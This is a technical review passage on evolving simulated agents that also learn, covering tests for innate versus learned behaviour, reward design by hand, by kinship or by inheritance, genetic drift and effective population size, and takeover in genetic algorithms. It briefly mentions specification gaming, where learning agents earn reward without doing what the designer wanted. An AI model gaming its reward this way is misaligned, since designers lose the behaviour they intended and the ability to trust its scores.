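The 1991 experiment left open whether learning combined with evolution does better than learning alone. These results show that it does, by 61 steps with a standard error of about 10. Evolution without learning did worse than even random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps allow so few generations. These runs were too short to test shielding, which requires time for behaviour to become innate and then for the evaluation to decay. Because the code is open, other researchers could now repeat the long run many times.

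### Testing what agents inherit

An agent's performance during its life depends on both what it inherited and what it learned. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can save the genomes from each generation and test copies in a standard world, once at birth with learning off and once after a fixed amount of learning. Watson and Wiles did this by comparing innate and learned responses to food. Bennati and colleagues cloned the agents alive at the end of a run and placed the clones in a new world, where they could not breed and their genes alone determined their behaviour.

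Tracking both scores over the generations is much more informative than tracking trained performance alone.

| Skill at birth | Skill after learning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rises | stays high | learned behaviour is becoming innate |
| stays low | stays high | learning is hiding inherited differences, or the task changes too much for innate behaviour |
| falls | rises or stays high | agents are coming to depend more on learning |
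| stays high | falls | the inherited reward is decaying, or learning is disrupting good instincts |

Another way to check for hiding is to compare how much agents' skill varies before and after learning. If newborns vary widely but trained agents hardly vary, selection has little to act on. In a shared world, experimenters can also count each agent's surviving offspring to see whether agents with better innate skill leave more.

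Experimenters can detect shielding by replacing the instincts of copied agents with random starting policies and letting the copies learn from their inherited evaluation networks. If copies from late generations learn worse than copies from early ones, the inherited goal has decayed. Repeating this test every few hundred generations could reveal the decay before the population is in danger. Switching learning off does not reveal shielding, because the innate behaviour of a shielded population looks fine.

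When learning hides too much of the variation in innate behaviour from selection, the usual remedy is to penalise learning, so that agents with good innate behaviour have an advantage. A designer can deduct energy for each update of the network or give agents less time to learn. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, cutting the number of trials from 1,000 to 100, with the rewards scaled to match, would raise the advantage of making the last switch innate from 0.1% to 1%. However, an organism with ten correct genes and ten switches would then have only a 9% chance of finding the network, down from 62%. Watson and Wiles found that the penalty in their model had to be carefully balanced, because the behaviour stays learned if the penalty is too small, and agents never learn it in the first place if the penalty is too large.

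It is therefore safer to keep the penalty for learning low until most agents can do the task, and then raise it gradually. If the population can go extinct, the experimenter should also watch the number of agents while raising the penalty, since the poor foragers that learning protects may be most of the population. Griffioen and colleagues propose allowing evolution to switch learning off. Watson and Wiles' evolving learning rate works similarly, and it fell without the experimenters intervening once good innate behaviour became an advantage.

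## Choosing the reward agents learn from

Lifetime learning helps selection only if the reward steers agents towards behaviour that produces more offspring. Griffioen and colleagues rewarded their agents for gaining energy, and the agents learned to stop mating. A designer can write the reward by hand, calculate it from reproductive success, or let agents inherit it with mutations so that selection removes bad rewards.

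### Writing the reward by hand

A hand-written reward takes almost no computation and is easy to understand, but the designer has to know which behaviour leads to offspring. Rewarding an agent only for each surviving child would be simplest, but Bailey (2025) points out in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* that this reward comes too rarely. An agent has to feed, grow and find a mate before it receives any reward, and an untrained agent is unlikely to do all of that by chance.

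Smaller rewards along the way make learning easier, but agents may then pursue those rewards for their own sake. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, warn that over-engineered rewards can lead to specification gaming, in which agents earn the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

A reward that works at first can also become outdated. Bailey tested this with simulated animals that eat plants, mate by touching and live for up to 200 seconds of simulated time. The animals earned 0.3 per unit of food, 1 for each child and 0.3 for each coin they picked up, although the coins were useless. They lost 1 if they died early. With ten new coins every ten seconds, the populations persisted. Bailey then raised the supply steadily to either 107 or 150 coins after 10,000 seconds.

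All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out because the animals spent their time on coins instead of food and mates. In half of these populations the animals kept learning throughout, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The animals would have earned more total reward by ignoring some of the coins, since they would have avoided early death and had more children, but no population discovered this in time. The failure was therefore partly one of learning, though lowering the coin reward halfway through would have made the problem much easier.

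### Rewarding surviving copies of genes

Abrantes and colleagues calculate the reward from reproductive success itself. An agent earns reward at every step for each copy of its genes in the living population, whether in its own body or a relative's.

They tested the idea in a 50-by-50 grid world that starts with five agents. An agent must eat one unit of food per step and dies by the age of 50 steps. It can breed between the ages of 5 and 40 if it has stored enough food. It can also attack a neighbour, and if the neighbour dies, the attacker takes half of its food.

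The calculation begins with kinship, the share of genes that two agents have in common. If agents $i$ and $j$ each have $N$ genes,

$$k(g^i,g^j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\delta(g^i_p,g^j_p)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the two agents have the same variant of gene $p$ and 0 otherwise. While agent $i$ is alive, its reward is its total kinship with everyone alive at the next step, including itself:

$$r^i_t=\sum_{j\in A_{t+1}}k(g^i,g^j)$$

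When it dies, at time $T$, it receives a final reward for all the copies that will exist afterwards, with a discount $\gamma$ for each step of delay:

$$r^i_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-T}\sum_{j\in A_t}k(g^i,g^j)$$

Suppose an agent has two children with an unrelated mate. At each step it earns 1 for itself, 0.5 for each child because each has half of its genes, and nothing for the mate, for a total of 2.

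The final reward can make it worthwhile for an agent to die. For an old agent with five steps left to live and a discount of 0.9, its own survival is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1. If a genetically identical youngster would starve at once without the old agent's food but live for 20 steps with it, the youngster's survival is worth about 8.8. The old agent then gets more reward by giving up the food, even if it dies as a result.

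Calculating the final reward directly would require continuing the simulation after each death. With a discount of 0.9 and room for 100 agents, it would take 88 more steps to get within 0.1 of the true value. Abrantes and colleagues avoid this by using a weighted average of the surviving relatives' expected future rewards, with more weight on closer relatives. An agent with no surviving relatives gets a final reward of zero.

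In one version of the world, children are exact copies of a single parent, so the reward is the size of the agent's family. The agents went through four stages. First they learned to find food and to attack everyone they met. Then they began to breed, and violence within families rose as relatives met more often. Next they learned to spare their relatives, which was easier because each agent could sense its kinship with its neighbours. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives eat them. When the researchers blocked attacks within a family at this last stage, the family became smaller, so the cannibalism had helped its genes spread.

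The clearest of these runs rewarded each agent for the food its relatives collected, a substitute chosen for speed. The original reward produced the same four stages, but less smoothly.

#### The comparison with evolution alone

Abrantes and colleagues compared their learners with policies from CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws sets of network weights at random and shifts later draws towards the sets that score well. Its fitness score was also based on family size. Each method ran on 20 processors and used the same network of 23,616 weights.

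The learners built larger populations, lived longer and had more births than the evolved families. The evolved families moved around the world in a diagonal line, so they reached each patch of food after it had fully regrown. This worked only when they didn't have to share the world with the learners. When the researchers put the best two families from each method into one world, the evolved families quickly died out.

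The comparison favours learning because CMA-ES was not designed for worlds where opponents keep changing, as the researchers acknowledge, and because it slows down so much with larger networks that they had to use a small one. They also did not train learners on a simpler reward, such as one for food and children. The results therefore show that learning from this reward beat one evolutionary algorithm, but not that counting relatives' genes works better than an ordinary hand-written reward.

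#### What the designer has to observe

The program must read the genome of every living agent at every step and track an agent's relatives after it dies. No real animal or robot could receive such a reward from its surroundings. Abrantes and colleagues describe it as "given by God" and possible only in a simulation.

The genes in their experiments are also just labels that never mutate and do not determine an agent's body or its network's weights. In the two-parent version, every agent uses the same policy regardless of its genes. The method therefore replaces the evolution of behaviour with learning. In a system with inherited bodies, the designer would have to decide which genes count, and agents would work to spread their current genes even when a mutant would do better.

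Rewarding agents for helping relatives can also reduce genetic diversity. Once the world had filled up, after about 100 steps, diversity fell faster when agents could recognise their kin. Members of large families met relatives more often and so got more help.

Rosseau and colleagues use a related reward that adds up what each agent gains, weighted by kinship, instead of counting living copies. They tested it on pairs of agents, each of which could give the other a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$ to itself. With this reward, an agent should help when $c < hb$, where $h$ is the share of genes the two have in common. This matches Hamilton's rule from biology, which predicts when animals will help their relatives. For example, agents that share three of four genes should help whenever the cost is less than three quarters of the benefit. In a population of 64 learners, one for every combination of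 six two-variant genes, the agents began to help at about the level of kinship the rule predicts. Without the weighted reward, none helped. The experiment confirms that learners respond to the reward as intended, but the designer supplied the costs and benefits. In a world where agents forage and breed, the main difficulty is working out what each action contributes to fitness.

### Letting agents inherit the reward

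A reward that evolves doesn't require the designer to measure fitness. It can also adapt as other agents evolve and change which reward is best, although it may lag behind.

Kanagawa and Doya tried this in 2024 with agents that forage in a walled two-dimensional world. Each agent inherits two numbers from its single parent, and its reward at each step is

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|$$

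where $n_t$ is the number of food items it has just eaten and $|a_t|$ is how hard it is pushing itself along. An item of food always provides one unit of energy, but an agent with a negative $w_{\text{food}}$ learns to avoid it and starves. Moving uses energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected $w_{\text{act}}$ to become negative, like a feeling of fatigue.

Newborns start with random networks, as in the later predator-prey study. The inherited numbers can therefore affect behaviour only through learning, which makes the results easier to interpret. Random networks also prevent the shielding that Ackley and Littman described, since newborns have no good instincts.

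All the weights began near zero. After about ten million steps, the food weight was positive for almost every agent in all five runs, and usually above 4. The movement weight became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in three. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns explore before they have found any food, though such differences between runs can also arise by chance. When the food moved to another corner after every 1,000 items eaten, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

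Selection was less reliable for rewards that mattered less. Some agents evolved a negative reward for poor food, although it still provided a little energy. In a world with poisonous food, the reward for eating poison was positive in most runs. The world could hold three times as much normal food as poison, and an agent that ate three normal items and one poisonous one still gained at least 2.4 units of energy. A positive reward for poison was therefore only a mild handicap, and selection against it was probably weak.

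### How fear of predators evolved

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) extends the method to two species and four reward weights:

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\frac{\lVert f\rVert}{F} + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $\lVert f\rVert$ is the force the agent uses to move and $F$ is the maximum force. The signals $s_{\text{prey}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ show how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 when none is in range to 1 on contact. Suppose a prey has $w_{\text{pred}} = -20$ and $w_{\text{eat}} = 10$. A predator at a signal of 0.5 reduces its reward by 1 per step, so ten steps at that distance cancel the reward for one meal. This prey learns to keep away from predators, so a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ works like fear. A positive $w_{\text{prey}}$ makes prey seek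 each other's company. Prey inherit only these likes and dislikes, and each one must learn how to escape.

The rule for energy is separate from the reward:

$$\Delta e = \begin{cases} n - c_a\lVert f\rVert - c_b & \text{for prey}\\[2pt] 0.6\sum_k e_k - d_a\lVert f\rVert - d_b & \text{for predators}\end{cases}$$

The sum covers the energy $e_k$ of each prey the predator has just eaten, and the other terms are the energy it uses to move and stay alive. The constants for prey are worth checking before rebuilding the system. With the printed values, moving at full force uses over 4,000 times as much energy as staying alive, but according to the text it uses only twice as much.

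Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard version five times with different random seeds, for 10.24 million steps each. Fear of predators became the most common outcome among prey in three runs. In the other two, most prey evolved an attraction to predators and a strong attraction to other prey. The researchers suggest that living in groups may have protected these prey well enough to make individual fear unnecessary.

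One of the runs where fear won gives this idea some support. About halfway through, the prey split into two family lines. One line formed larger groups, while members of the other were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lines coexisted for millions of steps, through several rises and falls in predator numbers, before the fearful line became the larger one. Grouping evidently worked well enough to last a long time. The run does not show that attraction to predators was itself useful, because it came with grouping and may have spread along with it.

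Prey also evolved more fear, and a stronger attraction to each other, when predators had wider mouths and could catch them more easily. With a larger food supply there were more predators, yet most prey were attracted to them. That last result comes only from the runs in which neither species died out.

#### Why pitfalls did not cause fear

Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took away 10 units of energy on contact. Two of seven runs ended in extinction. In the other five, agents evolved a positive reward for being near pitfalls.

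Food had built up around the pitfalls, so agents that went near them could eat well but risked damage. They often survived it, some after hitting pitfalls three or four times. An inherited reward reflects a behaviour's whole effect on births and deaths, and here the food apparently outweighed the danger.

The researchers conclude that active hunting is important in the evolution of fear. That is plausible, but the pitfalls differed from predators in several ways. They didn't move, they were less deadly, their number stayed constant, and they had food around them. Removing the food near the pitfalls, or making them deadlier, would help show which difference matters.

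### Adjusting the reward from parents' experience

Random mutation corrects a reward slowly. In Bailey's RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), mothers adjust the reward they pass on based on their own experience.

Each animal inherits a weight $\theta_i$ for every kind of reward, such as food, children or coins. It also inherits an expectation $E_i(\tau)$ of how much of that reward an animal should have collected by age $\tau$. When a mother gives birth, the program compares this expectation with the amount $A_i$ that she has actually collected, and sets the child's weight to

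$$\theta_i^{\text{child}} = \theta_i + \beta_i\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(A_i - E_i(\tau)\bigr)$$

where $\beta_i$ is a small fixed step. If a mother has earned 12 from coins and the expectation for her age is 9, her child's coin weight goes up one step. The child's expectation rises too. If she has earned less than expected, both go down. The penalty for pain stays fixed, so the other weights have something to vary against.

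This is Lamarckian inheritance of the reward. By itself, the rule would only encourage children to do more of whatever their mothers did a lot. It corrects harmful rewards because mothers who waste time on coins have fewer children, so most adjustments come from mothers who collected fewer. All the animals share one policy, which learning keeps updating, so newborns start with the whole population's skills, unlike those in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds.

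With RULE, 18 of 22 populations survived the flood of coins that had killed all 80 populations with fixed rewards. The coin weight fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04, and the animals left many coins on the ground.

Bailey then made the coins directly useful or harmful. When they worked like vitamins, adding energy and making reproduction more likely, the coin weight rose to its maximum of 1 and all 12 populations survived. When they worked like poison, 9 of 12 populations survived if the poison was weak and increased slowly, but none of 12 survived if it was strong and increased quickly. Bailey attributes the difference to how quickly the poison increased, but its strength also changed.

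RULE could also activate a previously unused reward. Bailey trained a population without coins and set the coin weight to almost zero. The weight stayed near zero when ordinary coins appeared, but rose to the maximum over about 15,000 seconds when vitamins appeared.

Letting bodies evolve at the same time made the outcome less predictable. When the coin supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived. Some evolved small, short-lived bodies and grew so numerous that they could collect nearly all the coins without dying out. When the supply rose quickly, all 12 populations died out. Bailey suggests that harmful variation in the inherited traits weakened the populations before the rewards could adjust.

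The tests compare RULE only with fixed rewards, so they show that changing the reward can save a population, but not that a mother's experience is a better guide than random mutation. A third group with randomly mutating rewards would test that. RULE also adjusts only the kinds of reward the designer has listed, so it cannot respond to something new that is not on the list.

### Which reward to use

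A hand-written reward is enough when the designer knows what leads to offspring and conditions will stay fairly stable throughout the run. In a world with steady food and no evolving opponents, rewards for eating and having children are often enough. A short pilot run can show whether the agents that earn the most reward also leave the most surviving offspring. Repeating this check late in the main run is useful because an outdated reward can still produce skilled, busy agents.

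Gene-counting rewards suit studies of cooperation between relatives, provided the program can read every genome. They reveal little about which goals evolve, because the designer has already supplied the goal.

Evolving the reward makes sense when the study is about the reward, or when conditions will change in ways the designer can't predict. It requires hundreds of generations, each long enough for newborns to learn.

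| | What changes | Generations | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanagawa and Doya, foraging | 2 weights | 300–400 | 10–12 hours on one A100 |
| Kanagawa and Doya, predators and prey | 4 weights per species | 473–501 for prey, 47–59 for predators | about 40 hours on one A100 |
| Bailey | 6 weights | 100 maximum lifespans | 1 million time steps, after initial training |

At these rates, five runs of a single setting take 50 to 60 hours for foraging and about 200 hours for predators and prey, not counting runs that end in extinction. Slow-breeding species need even longer runs. The predators went through only a tenth as many generations as the prey, so selection had far less opportunity to shape their rewards.

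Language models can now write and revise reward functions as computer code, which takes fewer generations. *R^2E* (2026) has a model combine the two best-performing reward functions into a new one, which requires a way to measure performance. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use no task score. They train one policy for each reward and test every policy on every reward. A reward survives if its own policy does better on it than all the others and better than random behaviour. Their runs lasted 15 generations in a card world and 6 with simulated robots and a balancing task. They produced 1.8 times as much variety in behaviour as a version in which the model revised surviving rewards without an overview of the population. But each new reward needs a policy trained from scratch, and a reward's survival does not depend on agents staying alive or having offspring. The method is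 better for collecting varied skills than for learning what animals in a shared world would come to want.

A designer who mainly needs a population that works can reduce the amount of evolution needed by starting from sensible hand-written weights, as Bailey did, and letting only a few of them change. The best ones to let change are the weights for things that strongly affect births and deaths, since Kanagawa and Doya's results suggest that the weights for minor things will drift.

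## Telling selection from genetic drift

A trait can spread through a population without helping the agents that carry it. Suppose a population has 20 agents, ten with a red mark and ten with a blue one, and the mark has no effect. To make the next generation, the program picks a parent at random 20 times, allowing repeats, and copies the parent's mark each time. The new generation has exactly ten of each colour only about 18% of the time. If it has 12 red agents, the next draws start from 12, and the number has no tendency to return to ten. The share of red keeps changing at random until one colour disappears, which takes about 28 generations on average.

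Biologists call this genetic drift. A neutral mark's chance of taking over equals its share of the population, so red takes over half the time here, and a mark carried by one agent in 20 takes over 5% of the time. An experimenter who ran this world only once might see red rise from 50% to 100% and look for a reason other than chance.

### Effective population size

Drift is faster in small populations. The standard model, called the Wright–Fisher model, replaces all $N$ agents at once and picks a random parent for each newcomer. The chance that two agents carry different marks then falls by a fraction $1/N$ per generation on average, which is 5% with 20 agents and 0.1% with 1,000. Most real populations drift faster than a Wright–Fisher population of the same size. The effective population size, $N_e$, is the size of a Wright–Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one.

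Population crashes reduce it. Since the loss of variation is proportional to $1/N$, generations with few agents do most of the damage, as *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* explains. The right average over $t$ generations is therefore the harmonic mean:

$$N_e = \frac{t}{\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_2}+\dots+\frac{1}{N_t}}$$

Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, gives an example with populations of 200, 100, 30, 400 and 1,000 in successive generations. The ordinary average is 346, but the harmonic mean is 96. The single generation of 30 causes nearly two thirds of the drift.

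Unequal families have a similar effect. In another of Waples's examples, ten parents have an average of 7.5 offspring each. If each parent has either five or ten, the effective size is about 10. If three parents have 25 each and the others none, it is 3.1, and if one has 50 and another 25, it is 1.8. These figures are for organisms with two copies of each gene. For agents with one copy, in a population of stable size, the rule is roughly

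$$N_e = \frac{N}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the number of offspring an agent leaves in its lifetime. In the Wright–Fisher model this variance is about 1.

Luck in lifespan makes family sizes unequal even when all agents have the same traits. If the risk of death and the birth rate are constant, half the agents die childless while a few live long and leave many offspring. The variance in offspring number is then 2, so the effective population size is half the number of agents. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, reach the same result by replacing a fraction $\rho$ of the population at each step, which gives $N_e = N/(2-\rho)$. This equals $N$ when every agent is replaced at each step and about $N/2$ when agents are born and die one at a time, as in most shared worlds. Inherited differences in fitness make family sizes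 even more unequal, so strong selection on one trait can speed up drift in others.

### The chance that a mutation takes over

Selection and drift act together on every useful mutation. Let $\phi(x)$ be the chance that a type takes over when it makes up a share $x$ of the population and has a fitness advantage of $s$. In the Wright–Fisher model, its share changes by $s\,x(1-x)$ per generation on average, with a variance of $x(1-x)/N$. Its chance of taking over now must equal its average chance one generation later. For small changes, this means

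$$\frac{x(1-x)}{2N}\,\phi''(x) + s\,x(1-x)\,\phi'(x) = 0$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ cancels, which leaves $\phi'' = -2Ns\,\phi'$. A type with no members cannot take over, so $\phi(0)=0$, and one that includes everyone already has, so $\phi(1)=1$. The solution is

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1-e^{-2Nsx}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

A new mutation starts in one agent, so $x = 1/N$ and its chance of taking over is

$$\frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

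According to *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (2013), this approximation is an upper bound on the exact probability. When births and deaths happen one at a time, drift per generation doubles but selection stays the same. Alexandre and colleagues show that this halves both exponents.

The table gives the formulas' results for populations of 23 and 350 agents, about the average numbers of predators and prey in Kanagawa and Doya's study of fear.

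| Effect of the mutation on fitness | 23 agents, replaced all at once | 350 agents, replaced all at once | 23 agents, replaced one at a time | 350 agents, replaced one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% advantage | 6.5% | 3.9% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| none | 4.3% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| 2% disadvantage | 2.7% | below 0.001% | 3.5% | 0.002% |

If all agents are replaced at once, a mutation with a 2% advantage is about 14 times as likely as a neutral one to take over a population of 350, but only 1.5 times as likely in a population of 23. If agents are instead replaced one at a time, and helpful and harmful mutations of this size are equally common, about four in ten of the mutations that take over the population of 23 are harmful, compared with only about one in 1,000 in the population of 350.

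As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection when the advantage is smaller than $1/N_e$. The workshop report *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) points out that researchers set the population size and so can choose how small an advantage selection can act on. Even in a large population, at least 96% of mutations with a 2% advantage disappear, so a trait's failure to evolve in one run is poor evidence that the trait was useless.

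### Did selection shape the predators' rewards?

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, the predators' inherited reward weight for movement became positive in some of the five standard runs and negative in others. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that predators need to save energy because hunting is difficult, but that explains only the negative values. They did not estimate drift, though their population figures are enough for a rough calculation.

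Each run started with ten predators, averaged about 23, and lasted 47 to 59 predator generations. In the Wright–Fisher model, a neutral mutation that spreads to the whole population takes about $2N$ generations, or 46 with 23 agents. With continuous births and deaths, it takes only about 23. The population also rose and fell, which lowers the effective size. If it spent half its time at 10 and half at 36, the mean would be 23 but the harmonic mean would be about 16. One founder's descendants could easily replace all the others by luck within a run, and a different founder's could do so in the next.

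The mutations were also large enough to change the sign of a weight. The weights started close to zero, and the program drew mutations from a distribution in which about one draw in 26 changes a weight by more than 2. If every birth brings a mutation, a family line goes through about two such changes in 50 generations, in random directions. Drift alone could therefore have given different runs movement weights with opposite signs.

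Another possibility is that selection favoured different rewards in different runs because the prey had evolved differently. In the two runs where most prey were attracted to predators, the predators' attraction to prey stayed near zero. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that predators had less need to seek out prey that came to them. If two of the five runs had near-zero values by chance, the probability that they would be these two is one in ten. This supports the explanation somewhat, but the evidence is weak because the pattern was found by looking through several weights in only five runs.

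In one run, a fearful line of prey and a more sociable line coexisted for at least 3 million steps, or about 150 generations. Although the two lines behaved differently, their coexistence does not show that selection kept both going, or that there are several stable outcomes. Two neutral lines that each make up half of a steady population of 350 would coexist for about 240 generations on average before one died out.

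Drift is the simpler explanation for the predators' movement weight, while selection may well have shaped their attraction to prey. A larger world with proportionally more food would help to test this, because differences due to drift should shrink as the population grows, while differences between stable outcomes should remain. Another test, which takes less computation, is to save a world halfway through a run and restart it many times with new random seeds. If selection is holding a weight near a particular value, the weight should stay close to that value in most of the restarted worlds, whereas under drift it should diverge between them.

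### How noisy a single lifespan is

One agent's lifespan is very weak evidence of its inherited traits. If the risk of death is the same at every step, the standard deviation of lifespans equals their mean. Among identical prey that live 167 steps on average, as in Yamada and colleagues' world, half would die before step 116 and 5% would live past step 500.

Consider two types of agent, one of which lives 5% longer on average. An experimenter who takes one agent of each type and picks the one that lives longer will choose the better type only 51.2% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

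$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\times 7.84\times 1^2}{0.05^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

lives of each type. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the difference between the means, both as fractions of the mean lifespan. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Even a 20% difference requires 400 to 500 lives per type.

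An advantage this hard to measure can still strongly affect evolution. Under Yamada and colleagues' birth rule, living 5% longer brings 5% more offspring. In a steady population of 1,000, a mutation with that advantage is about 50 times as likely as a neutral one to spread to the whole population. Large shared worlds can supply enough lives to measure such a difference, although lives in the same world are not fully independent. Kanagawa and Doya's runs have too few lives, only about 1,200 each from 23 predators over about 50 generations.

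A program that chooses parents by lifespan can reduce the noise by testing each genome several times. Averaging 25 lives takes 25 times as much computation and lowers the standard deviation to 20% of the mean, which is still four times the difference in this example.

Traits that matter only late in life are especially subject to drift. *Death and Progress* (Veenstra, González de Prado Salas and colleagues, 2020) describes the biologist Peter Medawar's argument that selection weakens with age because few individuals live long enough to be affected. Among the prey above, only 5% of births are to parents older than 500 steps, so a mutation that raises the birth rate by 20% after that age increases an agent's expected lifetime offspring by 1%.

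### Controls for drift

The easiest control is a set of neutral marker genes, which are numbers that mutate and pass to offspring by the same rules as a real trait but have no effect. An experimenter might add 99 markers with the same starting values as the trait. If the trait has no effect either, there is only a 1% chance that it will move further than all the markers.

Neutral markers are useful even in a single run because they go through the same population crashes and uneven reproduction as the real trait. When offspring inherit a whole genome from one parent, a marker can also spread because it shares a genome with a useful gene. The comparison still holds, because the real trait could spread the same way even if it were neutral. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, a reward weight for a signal that is always zero would make a good marker.

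Another control is to record the number of births and deaths at each step, then replay the run with the same numbers but choose at random which agents breed and which die. The population in the replay crashes at the same times, but no trait affects which agents survive or breed.

Randomising only the parents would change nothing in Yamada and colleagues' world, because selection there acts through deaths. Their run with random movement left that selection in place, so it was not a neutral control either. A replay can also underestimate drift, since family sizes may have been more unequal in the real run than in the replay, so it is best to use markers as well.

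Repeating the real run with different random seeds can show whether a trait keeps moving in the same direction. If a neutral trait is equally likely to rise or fall, it will move the same way in all of five runs about 6% of the time, so five runs cannot reach the usual 5% significance level by direction alone unless the experimenter predicted the direction beforehand. Six runs can, because they all agree by chance only about 3% of the time. The size of the changes provides further evidence.

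Selection is easier to recognise when a trait has a drawback. Attack strength in Yamada and colleagues' world has none, so selection should always increase it. If stronger predators used more energy, selection should instead favour an intermediate strength. An experimenter could then start some populations above that strength and others below it. Selection should move both groups towards it, whereas drift would not move them towards any particular value.

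Mutation can also push a trait in one direction when the trait is near a limit. Yamada and colleagues mutate a trait by adding a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. If the trait is at zero and the program does not allow negative values, half the mutations have no effect and the other half raise it, so the average change is about +0.4 per mutation.

With one mutation per 1,000 newborns, this bias could raise the prey's average resilience by at most about 0.5 over the roughly 1,200 generations in 200,000 steps, so it could not explain a rise of several points. It would matter much more if every newborn mutated. Replicate runs cannot rule out the bias because it pushes them all the same way, but markers with the same limits as the real trait will show its size. Kanagawa and Doya keep their reward weights between −100 and 100, and report that this range did not limit evolution in most cases.

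### When drift helps

Drift can help a population escape from a mediocre solution when every small change makes it worse. Veenstra and colleagues studied this with a scoring rule designed to mislead evolution. A genome is a string of zeros and ones. It scores one point for each pair of matching digits, two for each matching group of four, four for each matching group of eight, and so on. With four digits, 0011 scores 2 and 0000 scores 4, but getting from one to the other by changing one digit at a time means passing through 0001 or 0010, which each score only 1.

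The experiments used 64-digit genomes. The best possible score is 192, for all zeros or all ones, and a genome with 32 zeros followed by 32 ones scores 160. To get from that genome to either of the best ones by small steps, a population has to pass through genomes with much lower scores.

Each population had 50 individuals. The program repeatedly copied a random individual with mutations, and the copy replaced another random individual only if it scored higher. A worse genome therefore never replaced a better one, and the population usually got stuck. Veenstra and colleagues then added random deaths, giving every individual the same chance of being deleted after each generation. The best individuals sometimes died, and worse ones survived to become parents.

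When each digit had a 6% chance of getting a new random value, none of the 20 runs without random deaths found the best score. All 20 found it with a 12% chance of death per generation, but none did with a 24% chance. Runs with lower mutation rates generally needed more random deaths to find it. Without random deaths, even the best mutation rates succeeded in only 4 of 20 runs.

In a larger comparison, the method with random deaths succeeded in 190 of 200 runs. Age-fitness Pareto optimisation, an existing method that adds new random individuals to prevent stagnation, succeeded in one run. However, the researchers had tuned the death rate for this task. On a version with 128 digits, the best settings succeeded in 3 of 20 runs.

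Veenstra and colleagues attribute the success to genetic drift caused by mutation and random death. Deaths also make room for more newcomers, so more genomes get tried. The experiment does not separate this effect from drift, although the failures at high death rates show that more newcomers alone are not enough.

A fixed age limit also helped populations find the best genome in a grid world where predators with better genomes got more energy from their food. At a mutation rate of 4%, none of 20 populations found the best genome without an age limit. With a limit of 80 steps, all 20 did, and with a limit of 40, every population died out. Raising the mutation rate worked almost as well as limiting age. At 16%, 17 of 20 populations succeeded without an age limit, and all 20 did with a limit of 500 steps.

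Shortening lives and increasing mutation require different amounts of computation. Populations with an age limit of 50 and a mutation rate of 2% went through a median of about 970,000 individuals before finding the best genome, compared with about 190,000 for those with a limit of 500 and a mutation rate of 16%. Trying more mutation before shortening lives may therefore be better when every newborn has to learn from scratch. A designer who adds random deaths should save copies of the best genomes, because Veenstra and colleagues' 64-digit populations often lost the best solution after finding it.

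## Why bodies stop improving too early

Evolving robots often settle on a body early in a run and then improve only its controller. This is a form of premature convergence, in which a population loses useful variation before it has found a good design. Drift can cause this in small populations, but bodies also stop improving in larger ones, for two other reasons. In a takeover, the descendants of one early success replace everything else. In fragile co-adaptation, a body and its controller suit each other so closely that changing either immediately lowers performance. Selection then eliminates new bodies that could later have outperformed the old one.

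### Takeover by an early winner

Suppose a program fills each new generation by holding tournaments. It draws $k$ individuals at random, copies the best of them, and repeats this until it has $N$ copies. Let $Q$ be the share of the population that is worse than the best individual. A tournament copies a worse individual only if all $k$ contestants are worse, so the share in the next generation is $Q^k$, and after $t$ generations it is

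$$Q_t = Q_0^{\,k^t}$$

At the start there is one best individual, so $Q_0 = 1 - 1/N$. The takeover is practically complete when only one worse individual is left, so $Q_t = 1/N$. Solving for $t$ gives, for large $N$,

$$t \approx \frac{\ln N + \ln \ln N}{\ln k}$$

This estimate comes from Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. With 100 individuals and tournaments of two, a takeover needs about 9 generations. Tournaments of four cut this to between 4 and 5. Increasing the population to 1,000 with tournaments of two delays takeover by only about 4 generations, to about 13.

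The formula leaves out mutation and describes only the average case. With $N = 100$ and $k = 2$, for example, there is a 13% chance that no tournament in the first generation includes the best individual. Mutation still produces new variants after a takeover, but only of the same winner.

Takeover is faster still if the program adds one individual at a time and removes the worst. For a population of 100, Goldberg and Deb calculate that takeover then needs about 4.6 generations (460 births) even when the program picks parents at random. If the program also favours high-ranking parents, the time can fall to 2.3 generations. Gupta and colleagues remove the oldest individual instead, which avoids the extra selection pressure of removing the worst.

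### A longer leg with the old controller

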